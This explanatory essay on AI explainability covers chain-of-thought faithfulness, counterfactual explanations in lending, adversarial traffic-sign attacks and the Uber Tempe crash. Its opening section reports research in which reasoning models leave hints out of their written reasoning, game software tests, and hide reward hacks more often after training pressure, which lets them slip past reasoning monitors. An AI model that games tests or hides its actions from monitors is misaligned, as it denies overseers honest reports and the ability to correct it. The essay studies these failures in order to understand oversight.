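To test whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers can ask it the same question with and without a hint about the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very likely caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. Anthropic ran this experiment in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Models have changed a great deal since then, so current rates may differ. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), later work found that models trained to reason step by step are more faithful than others but far from perfect.

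Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and also when asked whether Y is greater than X. It also describes written reasoning that leaves out important parts of a decision.

Another approach is to test whether the written steps affect the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a cue pointing to one answer made a model switch to it in 58 of 100 examples. With the cue present, far fewer of the written steps had a real influence on the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models gave when they reached opposite answers to the same question. That reasoning was almost as similar as when the answers matched, except in GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed.

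Models differ widely in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested four models on short artificial tasks. On film reviews that mixed praise and criticism, removing part of the reasoning changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases for three models. For the fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, it changed the answer in at least 66% of cases on every task.

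A model's written reasoning can help people check the model even when it is incomplete. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that ended software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

Training can weaken this safeguard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

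Over the same run, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track actual hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

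The result is a good reason not to train a model on what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 research supports the same conclusion. After a penalty on its reasoning, a model cheated less often but stopped mentioning the cheating that remained. But Google's figures come from one small run that was not part of any released model, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate how often its own system leaves something out. The hospital would have to ask how the developer trained the model's reasoning, then test the system by changing the inputs it cites.

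## From brittle models to a demand for explanations: the argument and the objections

Brittleness alone doesn't show that anyone should get an explanation. The argument that leads from one to the other has four premises:

1. Models in use fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person.
2. Average accuracy does not show which predictions are failures of this kind.
3. An individual explanation helps to show whether a prediction rests on sound grounds.
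4. The people who control the harm from a bad prediction, or suffer it, need that information or are owed it.

If all four are true, those people should get individual explanations. The hospital studies and the attacks on image classifiers are good evidence for the first two, so most of the dispute is about whether explanations do what the argument requires and whether people need them.

A prediction is well grounded if it relies on cues that are really connected to the answer, as the state of the lungs is to pneumonia. A model that relies on such cues can still be wrong.

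### Four uses for an explanation

Engineers use explanations to find faults. They need faithful explanations of many predictions, including correct ones, because a model that relies on a shortcut usually still gives the right answer on test data. Feature attributions and heat maps suit this work because engineers can scan them for cues that should not matter.

A doctor may have only minutes to decide whether to rely on a prediction. She needs something she can compare with her own knowledge, such as a heat map, a short list of symptoms or a few similar cases. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is especially dangerous here, because it may lead her to follow a bad prediction.

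A rejected job applicant may want to do better next time or to have the decision overturned. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the first aim recourse and the second contestability, and point out that they require different counterfactuals. "With one more internship, you would have got an interview" is useful advice. "If you were white, you would have got an interview" doesn't help the applicant improve, but it is strong grounds for a complaint. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send has an obvious reason to prefer the one about the internship.

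Ruling out discrimination can require checking many counterfactuals. A model might still reject a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but invite her if both were different. Two characteristics give three combinations, and ten give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, even with only one alternative for each.

To assign responsibility after an accident, investigators need a record of the model's input, output and version. They can then change the input and run the model again to see which changes alter the output. But blame also depends on what the developer, operator and user knew, which no explanation of a prediction covers.

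Sometimes the fault is in the data entered into a model, not the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 entries. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. An investigator would find such an error by comparing the form with the court file.

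### Evidence that explanations expose unsound grounds

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice when a classifier relies on a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

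The team showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

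| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust is weak evidence by itself. The students judged only a bad classifier, so their trust would also have fallen if explanations made people suspicious of any classifier. The rise in the number of students who named the snow is stronger evidence, although a second look at the same photographs may have helped some of them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

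They also ran an experiment in which people had to choose between a better and a worse model. The worse one was the classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism that relied on words such as "Posting". The team trained the better one after removing many such words.

| Classifier | Correct on test messages | Correct on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
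| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher test accuracy, but people recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, usually picked the better one after comparing explanations of a few predictions. Other recruits improved the worse classifier by marking which words in the explanations it should ignore. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes of a person's time in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

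Companies have mostly used explanations for this kind of fault-finding. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanations, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The explanations were most often for the engineers who built the models, followed by specialists such as loan officers and content moderators. Feature attributions were the most common type of explanation, usually Shapley values.

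One company analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers found that a model for detecting raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. They could see this in individual videos but had no useful way to combine heat maps from 100 million frames.

The people affected by predictions rarely saw the explanations. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept returning the same few unusual customers for every driver. Other organisations worried that explanations would reveal private data, or found that the explanations conflicted with experts' judgement.

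Many organisations relied on experts to judge whether an explanation was good, which could lead them to discard explanations that reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut. The interviews are also several years old, so they are better evidence of what explanations can be used for than of who sees them today.

### Why an explanation cannot show that a decision was wrong

The students could tell that the classifier relied on snow, but not whether it had mislabelled a particular animal until they looked at the animal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn this gap into an argument that common explanation methods do not give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. Applied to a loan, it runs as follows:

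1. A counterfactual or a LIME explanation comes from running the model on changed inputs, so it describes how the model's output varies around one case.
2. Whether the decision is correct depends on the world. What matters is whether the applicant would repay or, since nobody can know that in advance, how likely people with her data are to repay.
3. To challenge the decision, she therefore has to combine the explanation with a belief about the world, such as "asking for a larger loan should not improve my chances".
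4. If her belief is true and the explanation clearly conflicts with it, the model must be wrong about at least one case close to hers.
5. It may still be right about her own case.

The team found an example in a set of 1,000 German loan records. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more improved the applicant's chances. The model is clearly flawed, and it got only 68% of test cases right, when approving everyone would have got 70%. But the mistake could be the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382, and neither explanation shows which.

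A made-up case, adapted from one of their counterexamples, shows that the refusal can be correct. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5, and its model's estimate is double the true chance for everyone below 0.5.

| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

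The applicant in the first row can truthfully complain that someone almost identical would have got the loan, but the error is in the other person's approval. A more faithful explanation would not help her, because even with the complete formula she could learn nothing about who repays without comparing it with data on real borrowers.

The argument does not refute the premise that explanations help show whether a prediction rests on sound grounds. If a heat map in hospital A highlights the scanner mark, the doctor learns to disregard the prediction. She does not learn that the patient is healthy, and most patients with marked scans were ill, so she has to examine the lungs herself.

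The argument also covers only factual mistakes, since Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave unfairness aside. If changing only a loan applicant's race would have changed the decision, she has grounds to object, however likely she is to repay.

It also matters how much the explanation has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The odd result about the German loan could reasonably start a review. But most models are wrong somewhere near most people, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a lender that reviewed every such result would have little reason to automate its decisions.

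They describe three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision. One is an error in the data, if correcting it changes the result. Another is a relevant fact that the model never received. The third is disagreement between models that the lender had equally good reason to use. Suppose the lender could have trained any of 100 such models, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. When all 100 agree, this minimum is zero, but they can still all be wrong.

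An explanation can still help someone find this evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that his predicted risk would be lower if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so diet is generally a reasonable basis for the prediction. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has given him too much iron. His diagnosis is evidence that the prediction is probably wrong, and he might not have thought to mention it without the counterfactual.

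### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Even if explanations expose unsound grounds, people may not need them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and no one is yet certain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors rely on such drugs because evidence shows that they work. By contrast, relying on plausible theories has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

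On this view, a hospital should demand the same careful testing of a model as of a drug. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand would lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to writers who call this preference a "lethal prejudice".

One answer is that the comparison mixes up two kinds of explanation. As Rudin notes, an explanation in machine learning is about how a model works, not how the world works. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain its effect on the brain, but she can name the diagnosis and the trial that led her to prescribe it, and a colleague can check both. The equivalent for a model would be the cues behind its prediction. But doctors can't always give such reasons either, because when they adjust a treatment for a patient unlike those in the trials, they often rely on judgement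 they can't fully put into words.

Evidence about a drug also carries over to new places more easily than evidence about a model. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while scanners and staff habits differ, and the pneumonia network did worse in Indiana. This supports retesting a model wherever it is used at least as strongly as it supports demanding explanations.

Hatherley and colleagues defend the value of interpretable systems in medicine. One reason, given in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, an earlier version of their paper, is that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. This could outweigh a difference in accuracy. Suppose doctors alone are right 85% of the time, a black box 95% and an interpretable model 92%. If doctors follow the black box in half of all cases and the interpretable model in 90%, chosen without regard to difficulty, the results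 are

black box: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% = 90%

interpretable model: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% = 91.3%.

The advantage disappears if good test results persuade doctors to use the black box more often, so this is a practical reason that depends on how doctors behave.

Other critics want to replace explanations of individual predictions with thorough validation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* notes the complaint that these explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning. It replies that even an approximation can help users understand the system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

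If a hospital must choose between validating a model and explaining its predictions, it should choose validation, because no number of individual explanations will show how often the model is wrong. But explanations can improve validation. For example, a heat map could prompt staff in hospital A to test the model on ill patients without the mark.

In some fields, validation is enough. Burkart and Huber give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where software has worked for years without giving explanations. Engineers can describe that problem precisely and check whether the system avoids collisions. Explanations become important when part of the goal, such as fairness, is hard to write down, or when nobody is sure the tests resemble the real world. Both conditions are common in lending and medicine, and the second is common in driving.

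These objections are mainly about what people need to get good results, but someone may also be owed a reason regardless of the results. If a lender's model is right 99% of the time, an applicant in the other 1% still has an interest in showing that the decision in her case was wrong. To do that, she might be owed a copy of her data and a fresh review rather than an account of the model's calculation.

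### Using a model that needs no explanation

Rudin agrees that people need to know the grounds for high-stakes decisions, but thinks explaining a black box is the wrong way to provide them. A completely faithful explanation could replace the black box, and any simpler one must be wrong in some cases. If a simplified copy agrees with the black box 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and users cannot tell which, just as they cannot tell from a model's average accuracy which of its predictions are wrong.

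Even a simplified copy that always agrees with the black box may use different information. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. This objection to simplified copies is weaker against a counterfactual, which is easy to check on the black box itself.

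Her alternative is to train an interpretable model from the start. CORELS, a method she helped develop, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. From data on defendants in Florida, CORELS produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for

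- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

and no arrest for everyone else. On the same data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, with its 130 or more entries.

Rudin therefore calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

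She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the organisation would have to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. Her weaker proposal would only make organisations report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

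Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables, where each entry already has a meaning, so it applies well to most lending. It is weaker for images and text. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text, and no short list of rules can steer a car from camera images. Rudin replies that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, but such a network is still much harder to follow than a list of three rules.

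The argument of Freiesleben and colleagues also applies to interpretable models. A defendant can read exactly which rule the model applied to him, but he cannot learn from it whether he will be arrested again. He can still check his age and record against the rule and argue that the rule is unfair.

### Explanation compared with other remedies

Brittleness has other remedies, and each would reveal something different about the mark-reading model in hospital A.

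| Remedy | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in hospital B | Accuracy falls from 95% to 50% | Shortcuts that work in both hospitals |
| Monitoring after release | Accuracy falls when staff start to use the scanners differently | Errors that have been there from the start |
| Uncertainty estimates | Very little, because every marked scan gets the same score | Confident mistakes |
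| Appeal to a person | One patient's result is wrong | Patients who never question their results |
| Individual explanation | The model relied on the corner of the scan | How often this causes errors |

Testing can find a problem and measure its size before anyone is harmed. Adversarial training goes further and removes some failures, but mainly those caused by small, deliberate changes.

Monitoring can pick up changes that nobody foresaw. Several of the data scientists who spoke to Bhatt and colleagues wanted an alert when the inputs drifted away from the training data. One organisation also wanted to know which of the drifting inputs had a large effect on the model. If a lender's applicants become much older on average but its model ignores age, the drift will not change the predictions. A fall in accuracy takes longer to detect, because the lender may wait years to learn who repaid.

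Uncertainty estimates are available immediately, and a hospital can use them to send doubtful cases to a doctor. This works only if the model's wrong predictions tend to have low confidence scores, which was not the case for the altered panda image. Disagreement between several equally good models can reveal uncertainty that a single score does not show.

Appealing to a person is often the best remedy for a mistake in someone's data. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention her debts. If the bank showed her the record and asked her to confirm it, she could spot the mistake, and the bank could correct it and run the model again.

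For harder cases, they propose letting people test their own "what if" questions on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. An applicant with ten suspicions and five questions would have to choose which ones to leave untested.

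## Self-driving cars: explaining a driving decision

A self-driving car has to work out many times a second what is around it, where each object will go next and which path is safe. An explanation of a driving decision should identify which of these steps made the car brake, turn or crash. How precisely it can do this depends largely on how engineers built the system.

### Altered road signs

Adversarial examples can also be physical objects. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2018 Eykholt and colleagues misled a recognition model by putting printed stickers on traffic signs. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a test by the security company McAfee in which a Tesla Model S read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph and sped up.

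One car misreading one sign is weak evidence about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) therefore tried three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks were meant to stop a car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed each altered sign to fool one of two public recognition models and relied on it also fooling the car. One car could detect only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, which gave five functions to test. The team tried each of the 30 combinations of function, attack and public model three times.

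The cars detected every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also detected the altered sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the car that could detect both types of sign, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. Results on research models did not reliably predict which attacks would work on the cars. An attack with a reported success rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign in all three runs.

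Part of the gap may come from how the cars store signs. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the camera could detect the sign. If it works each time with probability p, independently of the others, it works all n times with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 20, that is 12%. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so even if the camera has just a 10% chance of detecting it each time, the attack succeeds within 20 times with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

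Earlier studies had mostly averaged the success rate over many looks. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the model's weights. But memory cannot fully explain why the cars resisted, because the one car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that missed the stop sign had memory.

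The low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The team drove in bright sunshine at 5 mph, which gave the cameras far more chances to detect a sign than they would get at normal speed. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

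An explanation could help with some of these failures. In the McAfee case, Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have let someone on board notice the mistake and slow the car down. A hidden stop sign is harder to deal with because the car has detected nothing to report.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

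| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
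| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects of its type usually move. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It had no usual movement defined for an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

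A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before the impact would have left the car enough room to stop. The car was still 74 metres away when the software predicted, at that moment, that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane. Even with Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly it could build up to full braking, it needed only about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph.

When the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second in an emergency because the company worried about hard braking for false alarms. After that second, the car was designed to brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

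Investigators could piece this together because the software classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements in separate stages, and the car recorded the result of each. They could therefore find the fault without examining a network's weights. The records do not show why the classification kept changing, but Uber did not need to know that to correct the rule about earlier positions.

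According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions. This version classified the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is Uber's own, and because the software contained other changes too, it does not show how much the corrected rule contributed.

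Volvo simulated what would have happened if the car's original automatic emergency braking had been on. That system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, emergency braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements. In the other three, it reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph.

None of this settles who was to blame. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking whether the remaining one was watching the road.

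### What disappears when one network does everything

The Tempe investigators could read "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" in the records because the software used these labels to predict paths. A single network that turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands, as Tesla's 2024 software does, need not produce such labels. An investigator could still obtain the images, the chosen path and every number inside the network, and could edit the pedestrian out of the images to test whether she had affected the path. But the investigator could not read directly from this data whether the network had failed to detect her, had predicted that she would stop or had given too little weight to the danger.

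Engineers can test a separate pedestrian detector on thousands of pictures of pedestrians, but a single network has no such part to test. Motzkus and Bernhard write that engineers have to correct such a network's errors by changing the training data and retraining it, guided mainly by their best guesses.

Carmakers accept this loss because, with separate modules, a mistake in an early module carries over into the later ones, as it did in Tempe. Training a single network instead adjusts every part of it towards good driving. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and explainability. Some networks reduce the trade-off by also producing outputs that people can read, such as a map of where other road users will probably go. However, Gagvani and colleagues point out that these outputs do not identify what the network used to choose its path. A network could mark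 a pedestrian on such a map and still not take her into account when choosing its path.

### Looking inside driving networks

Two 2026 studies used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal numbers as a list of more readable entries, to find out what driving networks rely on. Both also tested whether this knowledge could improve driving.

Motzkus and Bernhard worked with a network that rates a large set of possible paths for progress, collisions, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. They found one entry that lowered several of these ratings and two more that were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero and scored the paths the network chose in a standard collection of recorded scenes.

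| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping a safe time gap to a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the net gain over the original network was 0.069. The car became safer and slower. Motzkus and Bernhard do not compare this result with switching off three other entries, so part of the gain may come from general caution rather than from removing a particular error. They also do not say what the three entries stand for, so the driving improved without an explanation of what the network had got wrong.

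Some of their other findings are easier to interpret. When they removed the rear camera's images from a second network, the entries did not change, so the network was apparently not using that camera. An engineer could drop the camera or change the training so that the network learns to use it.

Gagvani and colleagues built a smaller network that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction such as "turn left". It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The autoencoder's entries fell into four groups matching left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The team could identify the route instruction 98.3% of the time from the most active group alone, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the instruction was one of the network's inputs.

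In a more revealing test, the team varied the three inputs separately and measured how much the entries changed. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation alone and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the route instruction and the car's recent motion. The exact shares depend on how much the team varied each input, but they are consistent with a known problem. Earlier research had found that a network can score well on recorded drives using only the car's own motion, since a car that has been going straight usually continues to do so. A network that relies on this shortcut would fail when a child runs into the road.

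The team also edited the images. Turning a green light red made the network choose to stop, and adding a stop sign made it choose a shorter path. Individual entries were less dependable. The correlation between the strength of an entry's response to such a change and its effect on braking was only 0.172, so the response explained about 3% of the variation in that effect.

To improve the driving, the team trained a small extra network to correct the predicted errors of the 50 paths, without changing the entries. This reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the one the human driver took by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. Using the network's raw internal numbers instead of the readable entries gave 80% of that improvement, so most of the benefit did not depend on making the network readable.

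Only the first study suppressed entries linked to errors, which improved the overall score. But both studies used recorded scenes, so neither measured how drivers on a real road respond when the car ahead of them brakes early.

### Answers for passengers

Passengers need a much simpler explanation than investigators do. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews earlier research on when people want one. Passengers preferred explanations in risky situations to a constant stream of information, and drivers preferred to hear the reason before the car acted. Explanations can also help pedestrians. Waymo's cars have a roof display that shows people in front, and drivers behind, that the car is letting someone cross.

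Most explanation systems answer questions their designers chose in advance. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a 2025 study of passengers' questions, instead let people ask whatever they liked about simulated drives, while a person behind the scenes handled the replies. A language model could replace that person, but only if its answers are correct.

Atakishiyev and colleagues tested this with trick questions. They showed LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, five traffic scenes. It answered the ordinary questions correctly but failed on questions with a false premise. In their study of safety implications, they gave a video version of the model six clips lasting 4 to 12 seconds. It answered three ordinary questions correctly and got the other three wrong:

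- In one clip the car turned right. When the team asked why it was turning left, the model replied that it was avoiding oncoming traffic.
- In another, a misleading question led the model to mention a red light, although the scene had no traffic light.
- In the third, the car drove through a red light, and the model explained that the light had turned green.

The third answer is the most dangerous because it makes a serious driving error sound like correct behaviour. A passenger who was looking at a phone would have no reason to doubt it. Questions with false premises matter too, because people who can't see the road well may ask them in good faith. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest including trick questions in the training data, and they prefer no explanation to a convincing false one.

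The team picked the scenes deliberately and used models that are now old, so these results cannot show how often a current system would fail. The model also had only the clips as input, with no access to whatever was controlling the car, so even its correct answers were guesses.

Building the explanation into the driving network could tie it more closely to the decision. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses among four actions, such as "stop", and then picks from 21 possible reasons, such as "traffic light" or "obstacle: car". The part that picks the reasons receives the chosen action as an input, so its choice can depend on the action it has to explain. The paper also proposes a score that gives credit only if both the action and the reason are right, and that accepts 33 pairs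 of action and reason as valid.

This score would catch a car that gives a nonsensical reason for stopping. But it compares the reason with the correct label for the scene, not with the network's calculation. Suppose a car stops behind another car at a red light and gives the light as its reason. It would get full credit even if it had reacted only to the other car and would have run the light on an empty road. Editing the other car out of the image would show whether the network had reacted to the light.

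### What safety authorities ask for

Authorities mostly want to know whether a failure will happen again. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to require developers to submit a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary, before testing on public roads, and to check whether each developer's plans included suitable safeguards, such as monitoring the operator. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require an application for such tests and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

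All six recommendations concern how companies and states manage testing. None of them would entitle an injured person, or the family of someone who died, to an explanation of what the car did. In Tempe, the public got an explanation because the NTSB investigated and Uber handed over its data.

Crash statistics are useful for comparing fleets, but Uber's would not have revealed that its software discarded a person's earlier positions whenever it reclassified that person. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car.

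Records matter even more when nobody is in the car. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, and no one sees it. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision, and 94% expected it to stop the car there. An investigator would need to know whether the car detected the girl, braked, registered the impact and called for help. A recording of the car's speed and steering could show only part of this.

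Atakishiyev and colleagues propose a written log of actions and reasons, which would be easier to read than raw data. But if a language model wrote the reasons, it could record that a red light was green, so investigators would still need the original sensor data and the exact software version to check the log.

### Whether there is time to use an explanation

People often object that a car acts too fast for anyone to use an explanation, and in an emergency they are right. The alarm in Tempe gave the operator 0.2 seconds' warning, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. A sentence explaining the alarm would only have delayed her. Even several seconds may not be enough to take over safely. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who had four seconds' warning reacted faster than those who had seven, but took over less well.

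Some dangerous situations develop more slowly. A car can announce a planned lane change, or show the speed limit it has read, early enough for a person to object. This helps only if someone is watching and can intervene. A passenger in a driverless taxi may have only a stop button, and pressing it on a fast road can also be dangerous.

Engineers and investigators have far more time. The car in Tempe detected the woman less than six seconds before it hit her, but they could study those seconds for months. Uber's other Volvos were running the same software, so explaining this crash also revealed a fault in the rest of the fleet. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later, it had corrected the rule about earlier positions, removed the one-second wait and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

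## Banking: reasons for refusing credit

Someone refused a loan has a clearer legal claim to an explanation than someone hit by a self-driving car. US lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, and several overlapping laws now apply in the European Union. Lenders and courts still have to work out what counts as a proper reason when a model made the decision.

### How lending models go wrong

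Lenders have to train their models on old loans because it takes time to see who repays. If the economy changes in the meantime, the model's estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a lender earns £8 on every £100 it lends to someone who repays, and loses £50 on every £100 it lends to someone who defaults. At a 10% default risk, a group of borrowers earns it

0.9 × £8 − 0.1 × £50 = £2.20 per £100.

If a recession doubles the risk to 20%, the lender loses £3.60 per £100 on the same group. The model may still rank applicants in the right order, but with the old cut-off the lender would now approve too many of them.

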